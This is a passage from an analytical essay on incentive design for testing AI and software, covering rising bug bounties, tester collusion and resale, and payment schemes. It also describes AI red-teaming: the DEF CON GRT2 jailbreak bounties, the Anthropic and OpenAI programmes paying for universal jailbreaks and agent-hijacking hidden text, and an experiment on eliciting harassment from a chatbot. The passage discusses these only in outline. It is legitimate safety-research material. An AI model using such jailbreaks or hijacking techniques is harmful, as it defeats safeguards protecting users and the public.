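The organiser could instead pay a fixed amount to any developer that tests. This makes skipped tests rarer but duplicated tests more common. In the example, the best payment is 1/3, which raises welfare from 1.25 to only 1.33. Balcan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest payment that works is computationally hard in general, so it can be impractical with many developers and components.

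A better method is to have the developers compete for the payment. Each states how much it would want from the other for running the test. The one that asks for less runs it, receives that amount from the other and shares the result. In equilibrium, a developer with cost c asks for

1/6 + c/3.

The developer with the lower cost therefore always tests, and the two developers reach the first-best outcome. A rising-reward clock could achieve the same outcome. The table compares this method with the others in the two-developer example.

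| Arrangement | Nobody tests | Both test | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusive use, sold on a falling clock | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Secret results | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Free result after half its value is gone | 11% | 44% | 1.11 |
| Free result, one chance to test | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Free result and a fixed payment of 1/3 | 11% | 44% | 1.33 |
| Tester chosen by lot sells its report | 0% | 50% | 1.375 |
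| Free result, no limit on waiting | 0% | 0% | 1.40 |
| Free result, one claim accepted at a price of zero | 17% | 0% | 1.41 |
| Tester chosen by lot publishes for free | 0% | 0% | 1.50 |
| Lower request wins, the other developer pays | 0% | 0% | 1.67 |

The last arrangement depends on withholding the shared result from any developer that refuses to take part. Every developer then does better by joining, even though it could still test for itself. But if a developer that refuses will receive the result anyway, it can leave the other to test and gain 1 without paying anything. Only a developer with a testing cost below about 0.18 would then do better by joining, so about 82 per cent would refuse.

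Regulators can get round this by requiring tests. The British government awards most North Sea licences by assessing applications, which include a drilling plan, and then requires companies to do a minimum amount of work. In the 1970s, it usually required three exploration wells for every seven blocks in the most sought-after areas, but often only seismic work elsewhere. The government auctioned a few blocks early in that decade, but a regulatory manager quoted by Hodgson said the Treasury "raised a lot of money but nobody drilled any wells".

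## Bug bounties that rise until a tester accepts

When every developer will receive a finding for free, a falling price gives none of them a reason to act. A rising reward can still work because only the first tester to claim it receives the money, so a tester that waits too long may lose it to a rival.

### Schechter's vulnerability market

Stuart Schechter proposed rising rewards partly as a way to measure security. Buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so producers gain little by making it secure. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) suggests comparing products by their cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw. A producer might offer $20,000 for every new flaw and repair each one that testers report. Once the reports stop, it can claim that its product costs at least $20,000 to break,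 though the claim is weak if few testers were looking.

Schechter starts the reward low and lets it grow, so that it becomes large only when the remaining flaws are hard to find. Offering $20,000 from the start would overpay testers for flaws they could find in an afternoon. A producer can also measure the cost of breaking a competitor's product by offering a reward for a flaw in it. If somebody sells a flaw for $100, breaking that product costs at most about $100.

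In the version Ozment describes, one published reward covers every kind of flaw, and the tester receives a share that depends on the flaw's severity. A flaw that lets an outsider take over a computer might earn the full amount, and a minor fault in the user interface a tenth. Every report must include a program that exploits the flaw, so the trusted third party can check the report quickly. The producer releases the product once the reward has gone unclaimed for some time.

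The total cost is fairly easy to forecast. If the reward starts at R₀ and grows by r a day, and testers report v flaws over t days, the producer pays at most

rt + vR₀.

If the reward starts at $1,000 and grows by $100 a day, 30 flaws reported over 200 days would cost at most 200 × $100 + 30 × $1,000 = $50,000, regardless of when the reports came in. Choosing the starting reward and growth rate is harder than calculating this limit. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) points out that the right figures depend on how much work it takes to find a flaw, how many testers are competing and how often two of them will report the same flaw.

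### Reporting now or waiting

A rising reward can encourage testers to hold findings back. A tester who finds a flaw today may earn more by reporting it next week, and the producer cannot repair it until then. Before release, this wait may only delay the product, but after release it leaves users exposed to the flaw.

The risk of losing the reward to a rival limits the delay. Suppose the reward R grows by g a day, and on any day there is a probability h that somebody else reports the same flaw. Waiting another day adds about g to the reward but risks an expected loss of hR. The tester should therefore report once

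R = g/h.

Suppose the reward for a flaw starts at $1,000 and grows by $100 a day. A tester who has found the flaw and faces a 2 per cent daily risk that someone else will report it first waits 40 days, until the reward reaches $5,000. If the daily risk is 10 per cent, the tester reports immediately. If nobody else will ever find the flaw, the tester waits for as long as the reward keeps rising. An organiser can shorten the wait by raising the reward more slowly. With growth of $20 a day, the tester facing a 2 per cent risk would report immediately, but the reward would take longer to attract testers to harder flaws.

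A report of any other flaw resets the reward, which gives a tester another reason to report while the reward is high. But Ozment expects that after a reset, testers who have found valuable flaws will hold them until the reward recovers.

Schechter argues that competition keeps the reward down. The tester with the lowest cost cannot wait until the reward exceeds another tester's cost, because the other tester would then find the flaw and claim the reward. This argument holds only if the other tester would find the same flaw. Ozment discusses an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that testers find flaws more or less at random. If so, two testers would rarely find the same one, and competition would do little to discourage waiting. Ozment thinks it more likely that some flaws are easier to find than others, and adds that testers with similar methods may find them in a similar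 order.

Testers of AI systems seem to use similar methods. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) write in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* that even expert teams tend to fall back on familiar kinds of attack. Competition should therefore reveal well-known types of flaw quickly, but it is much less reliable for a flaw that only one tester has thought to look for.

### Other weaknesses of a bug auction

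Ozment treats Schechter's market as a Dutch auction in reverse, with one buyer and many sellers, and identifies several ways participants could abuse it.

- **Resale.** A tester can report a flaw and then sell it to criminals before the producer repairs it. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if attacks appeared before the repair, but this deters only testers who could sell the flaw for less than the withheld amount.
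- **Collusion among testers.** Testers could agree to report nothing until the reward reaches some minimum. Ozment recommends keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it has no outside competitors.
- **Planted flaws.** One of the producer's engineers could insert a flaw and share the reward with an outside tester.
- **Cheating by the producer.** When the reward is high, the producer could have an accomplice report a flaw it already knew about, which would reset the reward. This would damage its own reputation for security, and Ozment would also have the third party hold the promised money in advance.

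*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of a reward increase at Google, reports that brokers who buy methods of attack tend to offer rewards orders of magnitude higher than bounty programmes do, although they want only a few types of flaw. These higher rewards are a reason to take resale seriously. It would also be hard to keep the number of testers secret for advanced AI models, because only a few organisations can test them to a high standard.

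Attracting testers is also difficult, because they have to learn the product before they can look for flaws, and that work goes unpaid if they find nothing. Ozment suggests offering a high reward for the first flaws and committing to keep the auction open for a minimum time or until testers have earned a minimum sum. After release, the auction can become expensive because customers use the product in ways the testers did not anticipate, which reveals many new flaws. The producer also has to pay for reports that researchers used to send for free. Ozment finds the case for the auction clear before release but harder to judge afterwards.

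### Paying for the test instead of the finding

A sponsor can instead pay for the test itself and stop the clock as soon as a laboratory accepts. The two laboratories from the first section have costs of $300,000 and $400,000, but each now knows only its own cost and believes the other's is equally likely to be anything between $200,000 and $600,000. The reward starts at zero and rises by $10,000 a day.

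Suppose each laboratory expects the other to accept when the reward is halfway between the other's cost and $600,000. In thousands of dollars, a laboratory with cost c that plans to accept at b gets the task with probability (600 − b)/200, so its expected profit is

(b − c) × (600 − b)/200.

Expected profit is largest at b = (c + 600)/2, again halfway between c and 600, so these strategies form an equilibrium. The cheaper laboratory accepts on day 45 at $450,000 and makes a profit of $150,000. The other laboratory, which would have accepted on day 50, has spent nothing.

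The reward in this example rises past the second laboratory's cost because that laboratory also waits for a profit instead of accepting as soon as it can cover its cost. Schechter's argument seems to rule this out, but it holds on average, since the expected payment of about $467,000 equals the expected cost of the more expensive laboratory. Laboratories accept sooner when they have more competitors. A laboratory with a cost of $300,000 would accept at $360,000 if there were five laboratories, and at $330,000 if there were ten.

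Suppose the sponsor instead paid only when the tester found a flaw. With a one in ten chance of a flaw, as in the example with Ash and Birch, the cheaper laboratory could not break even until the reward reached $3 million. The sponsor's average cost need not be higher, because it would usually pay nothing, but the laboratory would carry the risk of an unpaid test. Some testers dislike this. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), seven bug hunters argued that pay should reflect their effort, not just the outcome.

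Paying for findings also lets both laboratories work at once. If the component has no flaw, nobody claims the reward and it keeps rising, which may tempt one laboratory to repeat a test the other has finished.

Assigning the task avoids this, but the sponsor then needs proof that the laboratory did the work. A laboratory that finds a flaw can prove it with a working demonstration, but a laboratory could report a clean result without testing anything. Suppose the sponsor's checks expose a skipped test with probability x, and the laboratory then receives nothing. The cheaper laboratory earns $150,000 by testing honestly and an average of (1 − x) × $450,000 by skipping the test, so honest testing earns more only if x is greater than 2/3.

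Occasional checks would be enough if the laboratory also stood to lose a deposit of $1.05 million, because the checks would then need to succeed only one time in five. A bonus for finding a flaw is a poor substitute for checks, because a laboratory that would receive its fee anyway would find the test worth running only if the bonus exceeded $3 million. The sponsor would also need to set a deadline, since no laboratory will start while another holds the task.

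### Bounties for flaws in AI models

Generative Red Team 2, an AI testing event at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2024, paid participants for reports of flaws in a language model called OLMo and raised the rewards while they were still testing. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that the organisers opened the event by telling the hackers they would fail to find any flaws.

AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that the organisers raised the bounty from $50 to $500 after half a day of judging. To earn it, a participant had to show that the model card, which describes how the model behaves, needed changing. The organisers also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made the model contradict the card. They then judged all the earlier reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. After that, they excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier.

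The organisers had found that isolated failures were too easy to produce. If a model behaves properly 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs only 100 attempts on average to find a failure, but showing that it fails systematically takes many more prompts and some statistics. The organisers therefore raised the reward only for demonstrating systematic failure. If they had used a clock that raised a single reward for every valid report, they would have paid $500 for isolated failures too.

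AI developers run their own bounty programmes. The table shows current rewards at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's are from its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and OpenAI's are from its announcements of its biology bounty (OpenAI, 2026) and safety bounty (OpenAI, 2026), and from press reports. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum for the safety bounty, and Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) gives the maximum for security flaws. A universal jailbreak is a technique that reliably gets a model to answer many different prohibited questions.

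| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Other AI risks, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security | Conventional security flaws | About $172,000, with bonuses |

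Rewards for jailbreaks have risen in steps. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in a later round, which it describes in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026. These programmes are not price clocks, because neither company promises further increases in its terms. The models and safeguards also changed between rounds, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean that nobody claimed the lower one.

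Even occasional increases can reward testers for holding findings back. The July increase also applied to GPT-5.5, which testers had been examining since the spring. Anyone who had withheld a universal jailbreak for it could now ask for $50,000 instead of $25,000. Waiting would have been risky, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised the full reward only to the first tester to succeed.

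When OpenAI raised its security bounty in November, it instead applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and promised extra money to researchers who had received a lower reward in the previous 30 days, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's illustration, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. Without the extra payment, reporting such a flaw a week too early could have cost a researcher about $45,000. But a rising-reward clock starts low in order to pay less for easy flaws, so paying early reporters the later price would defeat that purpose.

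Higher rewards may take months to produce results. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* examines the first six months after Google's increase and notes that valuable flaws can take that long to find. The number of reports kept growing into 2025, but the study could not isolate the effect of the higher rewards, because AI tools for finding flaws were spreading and other companies were paying more. Because of the delay, a clock that raises the reward every day could overshoot, continuing to raise it after a lower reward had already persuaded testers to start work.

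Large rewards can also attract bad reports. According to Clubic, curl, a widely used open-source program, ended its bounties in January 2026 because of a flood of unreliable reports, many of them written with AI. Schechter's market can partly address this by charging testers the cost of checking each report.

The developers' jailbreak programmes do not make findings available to everyone. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it, though Anthropic may publish it. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a confidentiality agreement. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, outsiders cannot tell which reports OpenAI has accepted or why. If Ash bought a finding on such terms and kept it secret, Birch might have to pay another tester to discover the same weakness. The sponsor of a shared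 clock would therefore have to require in its terms that results be shared.

### Paying testers for new kinds of failure

Testers duplicate less of one another's work if they look in different places. Rehse and colleagues tested whether paying for novelty would encourage this. They preregistered two experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. They recruited 521 people online in April 2025 and 554 in July, and asked them to make a chatbot write harassing messages. The chatbot ran on a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Each participant had three conversations with it and received no guidance on what to write.

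Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored the reply's novelty, based on how much its meaning differed from that of the most similar earlier message. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus proportional to it. The treatment group saw both scores and earned a bonus that depended on their product.

In April, the novelty score ran from 0 to 1, so the treatment group could earn no more than the control group for the same reply. In July it ran from 1 to 2, so the treatment group earned at least as much. For example, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 would earn 80 per cent of the basic bonus in the control group. In the treatment group, the same reply would earn 24 per cent in April with a novelty score of 0.3, and 104 per cent in July with the equivalent score of 1.3.

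Rehse and colleagues expected the treatment group to score higher on harassment multiplied by novelty, but it scored lower in both experiments. Its replies were less harassing, and its best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The p-values for the control group's advantage were 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July, but these come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to the original prediction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so the evidence that novelty payments backfire is only moderate.

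The payments changed how people searched. The treatment group's messages were slightly more varied, and among replies above a minimum level of harassment, the ones it received were more novel in both experiments. At some of those minimum levels, the group also did better on the combined score. A sponsor might therefore get better results by paying for novelty only when a finding is clearly harmful.

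The effect on costs depended on the pay scale. For each euro of bonus, the treatment group achieved more than the control group in April and less in July. The April result partly reflects the lower pay built into the design. Neither group sent significantly more messages than the other in either experiment, so higher pay did not seem to produce more effort.

The paper is an unfinished draft, and its participants were members of the public looking for one kind of harm in one model. Their pay formula also stayed the same throughout each experiment, so the results do not show whether people hold findings back when a reward is rising. The results do suggest that inexperienced testers may find fewer serious failures when paid only for findings that nobody has reported before, which is an extreme way of rewarding novelty.

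### An auction that rewards safer models

The regulatory auction that Bornstein and colleagues propose, described in the first section, also pays for safety, but rewards each developer for the safety of its own model. They observe that a minimum standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. A developer that gains 6 by deploying a model and must spend 4 to meet the standard will spend exactly 4. If the regulator also offers a premium worth 3 to the safer model in each random pair, spending 5 is worthwhile when the extra 1 adds more than 1/3 to the developer's probability of winning. The premium may also attract a developer that would gain only 3.5 from deployment and would otherwise stay out.

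In a bug auction, as in this all-pay auction, unsuccessful testers lose what they spent, but Ozment calls the similarity misleading. A tester's cost depends on how hard the flaw is to find, not on the tester's bid, and a tester that finds nothing cannot bid.

The regulatory auction does not determine who should run a shared test. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a given level of safety costs every developer the same, so in their model no developer is better placed than another to run the test. The premium may also discourage sharing, because a developer that shared a finding would make its rivals' models safer and reduce its chance of winning.
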